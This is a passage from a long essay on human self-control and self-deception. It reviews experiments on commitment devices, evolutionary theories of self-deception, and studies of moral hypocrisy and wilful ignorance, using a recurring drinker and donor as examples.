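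Experiments give a more mixed picture. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered a new account to 710 randomly chosen current and former clients. Clients picked a date or a savings target and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 clients (28%) opened one. Karlan, writing for the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, says the accounts helped customers save 81% more than a control group. The comparison includes clients who declined the offer, so the result can't be due just to the most determined savers choosing to open accounts. It is less clear whether the clients were restraining themselves or their relatives, since a locked account also protects money from relatives who ask for it.

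*Alcohol and Self-Control* (Schilbach, 2019) reports the experiment closest to the drinker's case. The study followed 229 male cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who typically earned about 300 rupees ($5) a day. When they joined, they reported having about three to nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks, they visited an office every evening except Sundays and took a breathalyser test.

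Schilbach randomly divided the men into three groups. The first group received 90 rupees per visit, drunk or sober. The second received 60 rupees if they had alcohol in their blood and 120 if they had none. The third group tried this sobriety scheme for three days and then chose, for each of the next two weeks, between continuing with it and taking a fixed payment. They chose separately for fixed payments of 90, 120 and 150 rupees, and Schilbach randomly selected one of the three choices to put into effect.

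Preferring the sobriety scheme to a flat 90 rupees shows little, since a man who was usually sober would earn more from the scheme. Preferring it to a flat 120 is more revealing, because the scheme paid 120 rupees if he was sober and 60 if he had been drinking, so he could not earn more by choosing it. About half the men preferred the scheme to 120 rupees. About a third preferred it even to 150, which meant giving up 30 rupees on every sober visit and 90 on every drunk one, or 10% to 30% of a day's earnings.

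These men may have been telling the surveyors what they thought they wanted to hear. Schilbach can't rule this out, but notes that the stakes were high and that the men chose repeatedly, with time to learn that the only penalty for turning up drunk was that they might earn less. Demand for the sobriety scheme held steady or rose slightly over the three weeks. When all the participants made the choices at the end, those who had been on the scheme were more likely to want it than those who had not. Unlike Caplan's drunk, who repents because he loses nothing by it, the rickshaw drivers had to give up a substantial amount of money.

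A sceptic could reply that the men were giving up money from a study, which may have felt less like a loss than giving up their wages. Their behaviour under the scheme is also compatible with Caplan's view. The scheme raised the share who arrived sober by about 13 percentage points, or a third, but the men mostly put off their first drink until later in the day. Their total drinking hardly changed, although many of the drivers said they strongly wanted to drink less.

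But the scheme rewarded the men only for being sober when they visited the office, and on average they did start drinking later. The men who received sobriety incentives also saved over 50% more at the office than the men on fixed payments, although both groups earned about the same. A preference for alcohol over everything else doesn't explain why a man would pay to start drinking later.

Few people in other studies have been so willing to pay. Schilbach lists three experiments in which between 45% and 59% of American students accepted a restriction on their later choices when it had no upfront price, but only 9% to 24% would pay between 22 cents and a dollar for it. At the other extreme, 86% of a sample of Kenyan dairy farmers accepted a 15% lower price for their produce to be paid less often, which made it easier to save.

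People may also choose commitment for bad reasons. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera and colleagues studied 1,248 members of an American gym. Many accepted contracts that rewarded them only if they visited often enough, even though the contracts had no financial upside. But about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. It is hard to think of a self-control problem that would make someone want both. Information that made members more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. Carrera and colleagues conclude that some of the demand came from mistaken beliefs and errors in judging what the contracts were worth.

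This makes accepting a commitment device weaker evidence of a self-control problem. Schilbach didn't offer to pay the drivers for arriving drunk, so we can't check whether some of them would have agreed to that too. But he took more care than usual to make sure they understood their choices. Surveyors explained the possible losses and tested the men's comprehension. Fewer than 7% of the men made inconsistent choices in any week, and those who expected to be sober more often under the scheme were more likely to choose it. Confusion probably explains some of the demand in Chennai, but it is unlikely to explain why a third of the men turned down 150 rupees.

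### What low take-up shows

Low demand for a service like StickK is much weaker evidence than Caplan thinks, because a weak-willed person can also have reasons to refuse it. He may wrongly expect to manage without help, as people often do when they plan to start tomorrow. Or he may know himself well enough to expect that he would fail and lose the money he staked.

That second fear is realistic. In *When Commitment Fails*, John offered people on low incomes an account in which they promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for missing them. Of those who signed up, 55% defaulted and lost money. People whose answers suggested that they were impatient and knew it were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less often. This fits the idea that people who only partly understand their weakness choose penalties too small to restrain them.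 If so, some people who refuse a commitment device understand their self-control problem better than those who accept it.

Some people dislike giving up control. Caplan himself passed on this explanation in a 2013 Econlib post, crediting the economist Bart Wilson with pointing out experiments in which people accepted worse outcomes to avoid being under someone else's control. Others restrain themselves in ways that StickK's figures don't record. A reader of Caplan's 2014 post mentioned Weight Watchers, a large company whose members regularly step on a scale at its meetings. A drinker who keeps no alcohol at home is also using a free commitment device.

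*Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* adds that signing up for StickK is an action like any other. If something in the drinker defeats his wish to stop whenever he passes a bar, it may also defeat his wish to sign up. Both the cynical and the naive theories would then predict his refusal. Acceptance is more informative, because it suggests that his wish to stop sometimes determines what he does.

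The drinker's refusal would be stronger evidence for Caplan's explanation if he had fewer other reasons to refuse. Suppose someone offers him a cheap device in the morning, when he is sober. He has used it before, knows it works for him, and doesn't mind the loss of control. If he still turns it down, Caplan's explanation becomes much more likely. It would be even more likely if he accepted the offer in front of his wife and cancelled it once she had left the room.

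## Self-deception as a means of persuading others

A drinker who accepts help in front of his wife and cancels it once she leaves the room is lying to her, and she may catch him. He would be harder to catch if he sincerely believed he wanted to stop. Some evolutionary theorists think this is why people deceive themselves at all. In their view, people who are wrong about their own aims can mislead others much as hypocrites do, but without knowing it.

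### Why a sincere person might be more convincing

The biologist Robert Trivers sketched the idea in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often gain by deceiving each other, they also gain by spotting deception. Natural selection should then favor some self-deception, because an animal can't give away a fact or motive it is unaware of.

Von Hippel and Trivers developed this sketch into a full theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that people who lie knowingly tend to give themselves away. Lying is also mentally demanding, because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story. If the story is found to be false, other people may punish a liar more than someone who was honestly wrong. A person who believes her own story avoids all three problems. The pretending donor has to remember to talk about lives saved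 instead of the guest list, and a friend might notice her hesitate. The self-deceived donor has no pretense to keep up, and if a friend shows her the figures for Charity A, she can truthfully say that she thought she was doing good.

Von Hippel and Trivers add that people who think too well of themselves seem more confident than they should, which brings them social advantages even when they aren't telling any particular lie.

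The first advantage depends on people being fairly good at catching liars, but in laboratory studies they do only slightly better than chance. The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele suspect that these studies underestimate people, because outside the laboratory we try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers. Even if they are right, the donor would still gain less from believing her story than the drinker would, because he lives with the people he is trying to convince.

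The theory also has to explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, which philosophers have found paradoxical. Von Hippel and Trivers answer that mental processes can operate separately, so a person's conscious memories and attitudes may differ from her unconscious ones, and what she does automatically may differ from what she does deliberately. Their answer resembles Davidson's idea of a divided mind, but adds an evolutionary reason for the division.

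### A mind with a press office

The psychologist Robert Kurzban, in *How Evolution Guarantees Human Inconsistency*, doubts that there is a single self to do the deceiving. He argues that an organism's words would match its actions if one central system produced both, but that a human brain consists of specialised systems with different functions. Some of these work against each other, such as the one that produces a desire for cheeseburgers and the one that produces a desire to be healthy. A person's actions over time will therefore be inconsistent. Kurzban thinks we should still hold people accountable for hypocrisy, but we shouldn't be surprised by it.

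This explains why people contradict themselves, but not why their mistakes about themselves are so often flattering. Separate systems could just as easily make the donor think she is vainer than she really is. The theory can explain the direction of the error only if whatever produces her account of herself has the function of making her look good.

Hanson's comparison between the conscious mind and a public relations department fills this gap. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, he says that such a department tries to get its high-minded story into the company's official histories, legal testimony and accounts. It also has some influence on policy by warning the boss when a plan would look bad, but profits matter more. Similarly, people will make real sacrifices to live up to their self-image when it is important enough, though Hanson thinks minor sacrifices usually suffice. The donor's $1,000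 is one such sacrifice.

Press officers often know that they are making things sound better than they are, so the comparison misleadingly makes the donor look like a knowing hypocrite. A self-deceived donor is more like a press officer whose managers tell her only what they want her to repeat.

Hanson and Kevin Simler later argued in *The Elephant in the Brain* that institutions such as charity, education, politics and religion serve covert agendas alongside their official ones. The writer Jake Seliger, reviewing the book in 2018, quotes its description of self-deception as "a ploy our brains use to look good while behaving badly". He gives the example that no artist claims to make art to increase his reproductive fitness, since saying so would impress nobody.

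Medicine is one of the book's main examples. Simler and Hanson doubt that patients spend so much on medical care only to get healthier, and suggest that medicine is also "conspicuous caring", a way for people to show each other that they care. In *Hidden Motives*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson explains to the philosopher Agnes Callard how this might feel from the inside. People who are ill, or whose relatives are, go to the doctor because they are sincerely afraid. But Hanson believes that much of the medicine they get does little for their health and mostly reassures them that others care. He says that when he is ill, he tries to worry less about whether he sees a doctor today or tomorrow, and to pay more attention to whether he and the people around him feel cared for.

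The medical example is weaker than it looks, even if Hanson is right that medicine does little. Frightened people who overestimate how well their treatment works would also spend too much on it, and they would be making an honest mistake about means. Callard raises a different problem, which is that a health official who accepted the theory might give people more of what they supposedly want by adding displays of care and cutting treatments that work but that nobody notices. She would rather officials kept a naive attachment to health. Her objection is about which of patients' goals officials should serve, and it doesn't show that Simler and Hanson are wrong about patients' motives.

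### Confidence that pays

The theory predicts that people will form more flattering beliefs when they have something to gain by persuading others. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in Munich, in experiments published in 2019. They gave 288 people ten minutes to solve 15 puzzles from an intelligence test and ranked them in groups of four. They then told half of them, the "contestants", that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. The other half, the control group, did not know about this yet. Everyone then privately stated the chance that they were among the top two in their group.

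The researchers paid people in a way that rewarded honest answers. Suppose a contestant thinks she has a 50% chance of being in the top two but reports 70%. A computer draws a percentage at random. If it is higher than her report, she enters a lottery with that chance of winning €3. If it is lower, she wins the €3 only if she was in the top two. If the computer draws 60%, her exaggeration leaves her with what she thinks is a 50% chance of winning instead of the lottery's 60%. Reporting too low a figure can also leave her with the lower chance, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

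On average, contestants put their chance of being in the top two of four at 62.0%, and the control group put theirs at 57.8%. Accurate beliefs would have averaged 50%, so both groups were overconfident, and the opportunity to persuade others accounts for only about a third of the contestants' overconfidence.

This first result was fragile. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it is not significant at the usual 5% level if one member of the control group, who gave a figure of 5%, is left out. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that this person was not in the top two and was being realistic, which under the theory should be more common among people with nobody to persuade. The better answer is their follow-up experiment with 400 people, in which the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%. They also tested other explanations there, such as wanting to feel less guilty about lying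 or to seem consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for them.

They next tested whether confidence made the original contestants more persuasive. Confident and doubtful people might differ in other ways, so the researchers varied the contestants' confidence at random. A computer showed each contestant a ball drawn from a set of 20. For those in the top two, 15 of the balls were black and 5 were red, and for the rest, 5 were black and 15 were red. A black ball therefore suggested that a contestant was in the top two but did not prove it, so people who had done equally well could end up with different beliefs about their performance.

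Each contestant then met four "employers" from the control group, one at a time, and stated in a single sentence their chance of being in the top two. The employers, who earned money for accuracy, had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language before making their own estimate. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by 0.32 points, though the data are compatible with anything from 0.07 to 0.57. More confident contestants claimed higher chances, which explains part of the effect. But among contestants who made the same claim, those with more private confidence still received higher estimates. This supports Trivers, because it suggests that people can sometimes tell confidence from bluff.

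In a third of the sessions, the employers first read a three-minute tutorial on signs of lying, such as fidgeting and touching one's face. Greater confidence did not help the contestants in these sessions, and the employers seemed to recognise who had done well. But very few of these contestants happened to draw a misleading ball, so the researchers could hardly separate the effect of confidence from that of ability, and the result is too unreliable to count for much either way. A reliable result of this kind would be a problem for the theory, since sincere belief ought to be most useful against people who are looking for lies.

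### How people come to flatter themselves

*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) examines how people reach these flattering beliefs. In the study, 600 people took an online general-knowledge quiz. Half of them first wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, then earned money for estimating their own score accurately. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order. Relative to their true scores, those who wrote the essay first gave estimates 0.82 of a question higher than the other group did. They also thought they had beaten 73% of the other participants, compared with 70% in the other group.

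These differences are small, and arguing that one has done well could have caused them. People in Bem and McConnell's study moved towards the view they had defended in an essay. The Munich experiments avoid this problem because contestants reported their beliefs before trying to persuade anyone.

Before their first task, some participants in the online experiment could pick ten quiz questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Those about to write the essay had answered 80% of their chosen questions correctly, compared with 67% for those about to estimate their score. The gap came mainly from the second group checking harder questions than average, rather than from the essay writers looking for good news. But when Soldà and colleagues repeated this part in a laboratory with 100 students, the essay writers did favor questions they had got right. The proportion of correct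 answers was 12 percentage points higher among the questions they checked than in the quiz as a whole.

The later steps are less certain. Online, being free to choose the questions did not significantly increase the essay's effect on people's confidence. In the laboratory, people who wrote their essays first gave score estimates that were 2.82 questions higher, relative to their true scores, than the other group's, but the two groups' estimates of their rank did not differ significantly. Soldà and colleagues conclude that the added confidence made people more persuasive, but reviewers in neither study overrated those who wrote their essays first significantly more than they overrated the others.

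### From beliefs about ability to beliefs about aims

The participants in these experiments were wrong about how well they had done on a test, and researchers could check their beliefs against their scores. The self-deceived donor is wrong about why she gives, and there is no similar record of her motive, so the claim that the same process produces her mistake is an inference.

Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes an experiment in which researchers paid people to present a man called Mark as good or as bad. According to William von Hippel, one of the researchers, people processed the information about Mark in a biased way, convinced themselves and then convinced others. This extends the evidence a little by showing that the effect is not limited to beliefs about ability. But the beliefs were about someone else, so the participants had no memories of being that person that could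 contradict them.

People might deceive themselves more easily about their motives than about their test scores. Schwardmann and van der Weele expect overconfidence to be most common where true ability is hard to measure, competition is fierce and success depends on persuasion. Motives are harder to measure than ability, so the donor should have even more room to flatter herself. But Soldà and colleagues, who also expected people to distort their beliefs more when they had more freedom to do so, found no clear evidence of it.

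The prospect of persuading employers shifted the contestants' estimates by about four to six percentage points. If the donor were only that biased, she might exaggerate how much she cares about saving lives, but she wouldn't think she wanted to save lives when she actually wanted status. Small biases may accumulate, and she has had many more years than the contestants to become biased, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

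### Whether the truth has to be stored somewhere

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (2011), accepts the argument about liars and their audiences but thinks that psychologists apply it too freely. He argues that a self-deceived person must have two representations of the same fact, one accurate and one distorted, and that the part of her with the accurate version must control what reaches the other part. An inaccurate thermostat is not deceiving itself, because it has only the distorted version. Having both helps the person impress others with the distorted version while the accurate one keeps her in touch with reality.

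By this standard, the Munich experiments show that people with an audience become biased, but not that they deceive themselves, because nobody tested whether they also held an accurate estimate. The students who checked easy questions are slightly stronger evidence of self-deception, since they must have had some idea which answers they had got right. Mele would count the bias alone as self-deception.

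The disagreement matters for the donor because an accurate record of her motive could lead her to avoid unwelcome evidence more reliably than a bias could.

Pinker also argues that self-deception without an outside audience would be a poor design. Suppose a business venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying at those odds, but a person acts only when she thinks her chance is above 50%. Natural selection could make her overestimate her chance at 70%, or it could make her willing to act at any chance above 30%. The second is better because she may use the same estimate for other decisions. Pinker compares the first to a person who always dresses too warmly and corrects this by making her thermometer read five degrees too high. She now dresses properly, but on a freezing night she leaves her potted plants outside and they die.

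If Pinker is right, the donor's flattering belief did not evolve just to cheer her up or to keep her giving, because natural selection could have made her enjoy giving without also making her believe something false about it. Evolution doesn't always find the best design, but Pinker argues that someone could use this to explain whatever people turned out to be like.

### Saying it without believing it

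McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, in *Protesting too much*, object that von Hippel and Trivers treat deception as a performance and leave out its moral burden. If a smooth performance is so valuable, they ask, why isn't everyone a psychopath? They suggest that people deceive themselves so that they can keep seeing themselves as moral. Their example is a joke that the Victorian prime minister Gladstone, like every other politician, had a card up his sleeve, but thought the Lord had put it there.

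They describe this as "self-signaling". One part of the mind produces messages about what sort of person someone is, and another part interprets them. The two parts can't share information directly, so the second has to rely on the person's words and actions. It may discount a flattering message, as a listener discounts a boast, but it gives more weight to an unflattering one because that has no obvious ulterior motive.

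As a result, a person may keep saying something she no longer finds convincing. Each spring the donor tells herself that she is going to the gala to save lives. Saying it no longer reassures her much, but if she stopped, she would take her silence as an admission that it wasn't true. What she says then differs from what she believes, so calling her deluded is misleading. She resembles the wife with the unfaithful husband in Funkhouser's example.

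Von Hippel and Trivers can reply that the contestants in Munich reported inflated beliefs even in private, when honesty earned them more money. This makes empty talk a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because someone trying to reassure herself doesn't need an audience. The Munich follow-up found no sign that people became overconfident to spare themselves guilt, which counts slightly against McKay and colleagues. But exaggerating a puzzle score is a minor wrong, and people might feel guiltier about taking undeserved credit for generosity.

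*Get thee to a laboratory* (Dunning, 2011) proposes that people deceive others better by not caring about the truth. A donor who never asks whether the gala saves lives, for example, doesn't have to hide a lie or defend a belief. This would describe many people well, but it doesn't explain the Munich results, because the contestants' private estimates went up and indifference would not have raised them.

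### Functions and motives

Even if self-deception evolved because it helped people win allies, it doesn't follow that the donor is trying to win allies. Slogans about hidden motives can obscure this distinction. In Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception (Ep. 35)* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen sums up Hanson's views with phrases like "medicine is not about health". This could mean that patients secretly want something other than health. It could also mean that the benefits that shaped our habits of seeking and giving care had little to do with health, in which case patients might want exactly what they say they want.

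Hanson tells Callard that his book is mostly about "distal" motives, the evolutionary and cultural pressures that shaped a kind of behavior, rather than "proximate" motives, the plans in a person's head. He suggests that hypocrisy might be a difference between a person's distal motives and the proximate motives she claims to have.

Callard does not think this is hypocrisy. Sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, but many people want sex without wanting children, and they are not hypocrites for saying so. Learning about evolution would not turn their desire into a desire for children. She says it does not teach her anything about her own desires either.

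Hanson replies that the evolutionary explanation covers details that a person's own account leaves unexplained, such as whom she finds attractive and when. He adds that people present their own account as the main thing anyone needs to know about their behavior, which is often false. Both points are fair, but neither shows that reproduction is her aim. Someone who uses contraception prevents the result that explains why sexual desire evolved so that she can satisfy the desire, which would make no sense if her secret aim were to have children.

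The same reasoning applies to the donor. Suppose people are generous because generosity brought their ancestors a good reputation. If she would give up a prestigious gala for an obscure charity that saved more lives, reputation is at most the evolutionary function of her generosity. If she keeps track of who will be at each gala and chooses accordingly, reputation is a hidden motive guiding her choices.

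Hanson might say that giving to an obscure charity proves less than it seems to. He imagines a secret gift with a 1% chance of coming to light. If people who found out gave the donor 100 times the usual credit because she tried so hard to hide it, her expected credit would be 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as for a public gift. The figure of 100 is only an assumption. If it were correct, secret giving could earn as much credit on average as public giving, which might help to explain how it evolved, but this would not show that a woman who gives secretly hopes someone will find out. Callard also sees nothing unreasonable in wanting people to know about a good deed.

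Hanson also tells Callard that the best way to convince people that you sincerely accept their norms is often to accept them sincerely, because lying is hard and people give themselves away. This raises a larger problem for the theory, since natural selection could then have made people who want to help others, instead of people who only think they do. Von Hippel and Trivers could answer that the false belief is more useful, because it wins the same trust without the sacrifices of acting on it. Which is more likely depends on what other people can check. The donor's friends see her at the gala and never ask how many lives she saved, so a false belief would serve her as well as a true one.

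### Deluded, hypocritical or both

If the theory is right about the donor, she is deluded and not a knowing hypocrite, though under broader definitions, such as Rossi's or Bloomfield's, she could also be a hypocrite.

The process that gave her the belief works much like hypocrisy, because she benefits when her friends think better of her than they would if they knew why she gives. But an evolved process has no values and doesn't claim to have any, so it can be called hypocritical only as a figure of speech. If we attributed its "strategy" to the donor, we would have to say that she planned to mislead her friends, but the point of the theory is that she could mislead them without planning to.

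Hanson is willing to call people hypocrites when their ignorance protects them from accusations of breaking a norm, though he says he doesn't much care what the word means. Callard suggests that people reserve it for those who are fairly close to being conscious of their self-deception. For instance, a person might count as a hypocrite if she could easily find out that she wasn't committed to her ideal but avoided doing so. Hanson agrees that people use the word this way, and says that critics of his book have made the same complaint.

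Callard's distinction separates donors whom the evolutionary theory groups together. One donor, if shown her record of gifts and guest lists, would see at once that she had been giving to enjoy the other guests' company. Another could study the same record at length, accept everything biologists say about reputation and generosity, and still find in herself only a wish to help. The same evolutionary history may explain why both believe they give to help, but only the first comes close to being a hypocrite.

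## Experiments that separate hidden motives from honest mistakes

Researchers can test for a hidden motive by changing what someone stands to gain from a mistake and seeing whether she still makes it. An honest mistake should persist when it stops being useful to her, while a motivated one should shrink or disappear. Such experiments are useful because researchers rarely have a record of gifts and guest lists that would reveal why a person gives.

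### Removing the benefit

The aunt who asked the donor to choose a charity for an anonymous bequest was in effect running this test. Nobody at the gala would hear about the bequest, so it could not affect the donor's standing. If the donor had been honestly mistaken about the charities, she would have named the gala charity. She named Charity A instead, which suggests something she gained from the gala had been influencing her usual choice.

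One person may choose differently on two occasions for all sorts of reasons, so experimenters compare groups and let chance decide who goes into which. Let *a* be the share of people who make a mistake when it benefits them, and *b* the share who make it when it doesn't. The fraction of the first group's mistakes that the benefit explains is

(*a* − *b*) / *a*

If 60% of people make a mistake when they gain from it and 45% make it when they don't, the gain explains a quarter (15/60) of the mistakes made by those who gain. The rest have some other cause, such as inattention.

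Inferring a goal from conduct requires an assumption about how people choose, and this calculation assumes that both groups think equally carefully. But people with no money of their own at stake might stop paying attention and make more honest mistakes, which would raise *b* and make the motive look less important than it is. A motivated belief can also become a habit. After ten years of praising the gala, the donor might pick it for her aunt's bequest without thinking, even though she first came to believe in it because she wanted standing. If a mistake shrinks when the motive is removed, that is therefore better evidence of a motive than its persistence would be of innocence.

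### Flipping a coin for the better task

*In a Very Different Voice* (1997), by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, tested whether people who adopt a fair procedure then abide by it. Each participant had to divide two tasks, one offering a reward and the other dull, between themselves and another person. When the researchers said nothing about morality, 16 of 20 participants took the better task. Only one said afterwards that this had been moral, so at most a few of them can have been honestly mistaken about what was fair.

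In the next study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten took the better task. A fair coin produces nine or more wins in ten flips only about 1% of the time. About five of the ten would have won honestly, so the results don't show which participants cheated, but most who lost the flip seem to have ignored it. In a third study, participants could accept the experimenter's assignment of the tasks, and they were more likely to do so when it gave them the better one.

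The coin leaves a little room for honest error. Someone who hadn't decided what heads meant might look at the coin and sincerely "remember" that heads was good for them. Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, ruled this out by marking the coin to show who would get which task. Some participants still took the better task after losing. On a nine-point scale, people who cheated on the flip rated the morality of their decision at 5.56 on average, compared with 3.89 for people who took the better task without flipping. The flip had made no difference to who got the better task, but it seems to have made people feel better about taking it. Batson, Thompson and Chen, in another paper called *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether people who had honestly won the flip accounted for the higher ratings, and found no support for that explanation.

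Batson and colleagues suspected that people keep a good opinion of themselves by not comparing their behavior with their own standards. A mirror makes this comparison harder to avoid by drawing people's attention to themselves. When participants made the decision in front of a mirror, those who flipped the coin took the better task only about half the time, as expected with a fair coin. The groups were small, but the result is hard to explain as honest error. The mirror didn't change the coin or the tasks, so people who were merely misreading the coin would have continued to do so.

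### Choosing not to know

People who want an excuse don't need to cheat if they can avoid finding out what their choice will do. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this with a game in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). One player chooses between two options, knowing that option A pays her $6 and option B pays her $5. What an anonymous second player earns depends on her choice and on which of two payment schemes applies.

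| | If their interests conflict | If their interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the other player | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the other player |
| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the other player | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the other player |

The schemes are equally likely, and the chooser can click a button to find out for free which one applies. If the players' interests agree, option A is better for both. If they conflict, the chooser can give up $1 so that the other player gains $4. Anyone who cares about the other player has a reason to click, but 44% of the choosers did not.

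Some players who left the information hidden may have meant to take the $6 whatever happened to the other player, so the information was useless to them. Some may have overlooked the button or not bothered with it. Dana and colleagues suspected that others would have chosen option B if they had known about a conflict, and preferred not to know. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, using a double-blind design that hid each person's choices from the experimenters and the other players. With their choices hidden, people who used ignorance as an excuse must have been trying largely to justify their choices to themselves.

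*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. On average, 40% of participants avoided learning the consequences of their choices. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when researchers gave it to them. If only people who would have been selfish anyway had avoided it, there would have been no such gap. Some people who would have been generous if told must therefore have chosen selfishly without looking.

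People who chose to look were also more generous than people who were simply told. *Why do we engage in wilful ignorance?* (Emily Reynolds, British Psychological Society, 2023) reports a difference of 6.9 percentage points. Clicking the button probably didn't make anyone kinder. Many selfish people who had the choice never clicked, so those who did were more generous to begin with, whereas the group that was told included selfish people too. If people had overlooked the button at random, those who found it would have been no more generous than anyone else.

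These results show that ignorance is not random, but careless people may also care less about others. Studies that removed the excuse provide more direct evidence. In two of the studies that Reynolds describes, participants revealed how altruistic they were before saying whether they wanted the information. Ignorance could no longer hide their selfishness, and 80% were willing to have the information. In other studies, between 20% and 40% of participants said they would pay to remain ignorant of harm to other people, which someone who had just overlooked a button would have no reason to do.

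People will pay to remain ignorant when a choice has moral stakes, but many of them don't want ignorance very badly. Serra-Garcia and Szech (2019), in *The (In)Elasticity of Moral Ignorance*, found a significant willingness to pay for ignorance, measured against versions of the choice with no moral stakes. Yet the demand for ignorance shifted by about 50% when a small financial incentive turned from negative to positive.

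### Why the rate varies so much

The average is 40%, but results differ widely between experiments. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, looked at 14 published studies of the game and found that the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%.

How many participants stay ignorant depends a lot on what happens if they do nothing. In an earlier experiment of Grossman's, ignorance was most common when participants stayed ignorant unless they asked to know the payments, less common when they had to choose one way or the other, and least common when they learned the payments unless they declined to. Grossman and Hua think this is because ignorance is a worse excuse when a person has had to ask for it. The pattern also looks like laziness, since a strong wish for an excuse ought to survive a change of default. But they answer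 that participants easily overcame the default when ignorance would not have excused a selfish choice, so the effort of clicking can't have been what stopped them.

They may be right about many participants, but they accept that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning could explain a sizable share of the ignorance. Other details of the experiments have effects that nobody fully understands. Putting the information and the payment choice on separate screens substantially reduced ignorance in one study but made almost no difference in another. Small changes in wording can also matter a great deal, according to pilot studies. Grossman and Hua also list null results among Norwegian participants, in some experiments with donations, and in settings that involve trust. A few people avoid information to be generous, apparently so that they won't be tempted to back out.

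We can't infer from these percentages how likely the donor is to have a hidden motive. The experiments also mostly test people on their own, while she is surrounded by friends who share her view of the gala. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out that people can keep up a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it.

### How much ignorance remains without the excuse

To measure how much of the ignorance is an excuse, researchers need to know how often people fail to look when they have nothing to excuse. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured this by changing only who received the chooser's earnings. The money went to a third person, so the chooser was deciding between payments to two strangers. She could not be selfish, so she had nothing to hide from herself or anyone else. If she wanted to seem fair, she could look at the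 payments and pick the fair option without losing any money.

In six studies, between 62% and 73% of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and between 41% and 56% avoided it when only strangers' money was. The rates in the first study were 67% and 54%, so concern for their image explains 13 of the 67 percentage points, or 19% of the avoidance. The estimated share ranged from 14% to 34% across the six studies. Most participants were online workers playing for 60 cents or less, but the pattern was similar among students at the University of Pennsylvania and among online workers playing for ten times as much. Exley and Kessler advise against relying heavily on the exact percentages, which varied between studies.

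Earlier researchers tended to get a much larger figure by comparing the share of people who avoided the information with the share who chose selfishly when they knew the consequences. In the first study, about a third of people knowingly took the extra money at the other player's expense. Subtracting that share from the 67% who avoided the information would attribute about half of the avoidance to image. But this method counts kind people who overlooked the button as hiding from the truth. It also leaves out selfish people who would have taken the money anyway but felt better not knowing.

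People might pay less attention to strangers' money than to their own, which would make the image motive look smaller than it is. To check this, Exley and Kessler tested a version in which the chooser received both payments, so she had more money at stake than in the original game and nobody to be selfish towards. In that study, 55% of these choosers avoided the information, compared with 56% of those choosing for strangers, so inattention to other people's money doesn't seem to have distorted the result.

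The researchers also tried to find out what explained the remaining ignorance. In one variation, the first person earned 50 cents from either option, so the two people's interests could never conflict. In another, participants could not choose a payment until they had said whether they wanted the information.

| Whose money was at stake | Could their interests conflict? | Had to say whether they wanted to know? | Share who avoided the information |
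|---|---|---|---|
| The chooser's and a stranger's | Yes | No | 62–73% |
| Two strangers' | Yes | No | 41–56% |
| The chooser's and a stranger's | No | No | 44–47% |
| Two strangers' | No | No | 43–45% |
| The chooser's and a stranger's | No | Yes | 25% |
| Two strangers' | No | Yes | 20% |
| The chooser's and a stranger's | Yes | Yes | 21% |

Nearly half of the participants did not look at the payments even when they had no selfish reason to avoid looking and could have helped a stranger at no cost to themselves. They did care about the stranger, because 92% of people chose the option that was better for the other person when the researchers told them the payments in this version of the game. Having to answer a direct question cut avoidance by more than half, so much of it was probably due to inattention, confusion or laziness.

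The last row is harder to interpret. These people could have used ignorance as an excuse to keep more money, but they avoided the information no more often than people who needed no excuse. Inattention may have been the main problem all along. Or, as Grossman and Hua suggest, people may give up the excuse once they would have to ask to stay ignorant. The comparison is also rough because the figures come from different studies.

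The fact that the donor has never looked up how many lives the gala saves is therefore weak evidence of a hidden motive. It would be stronger evidence if the charity offered on its donation form to show her the figures and she ticked "no".

### Mistakes that suit the person who makes them

The donor might also look at the figures and misread them. In *Motivated Errors* (2024), Exley and Kessler tested whether people reason worse when a mistake would give them an excuse to be selfish. According to the paper's 2022 version, 5,432 people took part in three sets of experiments. One set involved addition, which leaves little room for honest confusion. People made errors when the errors could help justify a selfish choice, and the errors disappeared when the researchers removed the selfish motive. If people had simply been bad at adding, they would have kept making them.

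The other experiments used two errors that people often make innocently. Correlation neglect means treating pieces of information from the same source as if they were independent. For example, the donor might count three friends' praise for the gala charity as three recommendations, although all three were repeating the same leaflet. Anchoring means shifting an estimate towards a number one has just seen. Selfish motives could increase or reduce both errors. If self-interest had merely distracted people, it should only have increased them. It probably also reduced them because people took more care when the error did not suit them.

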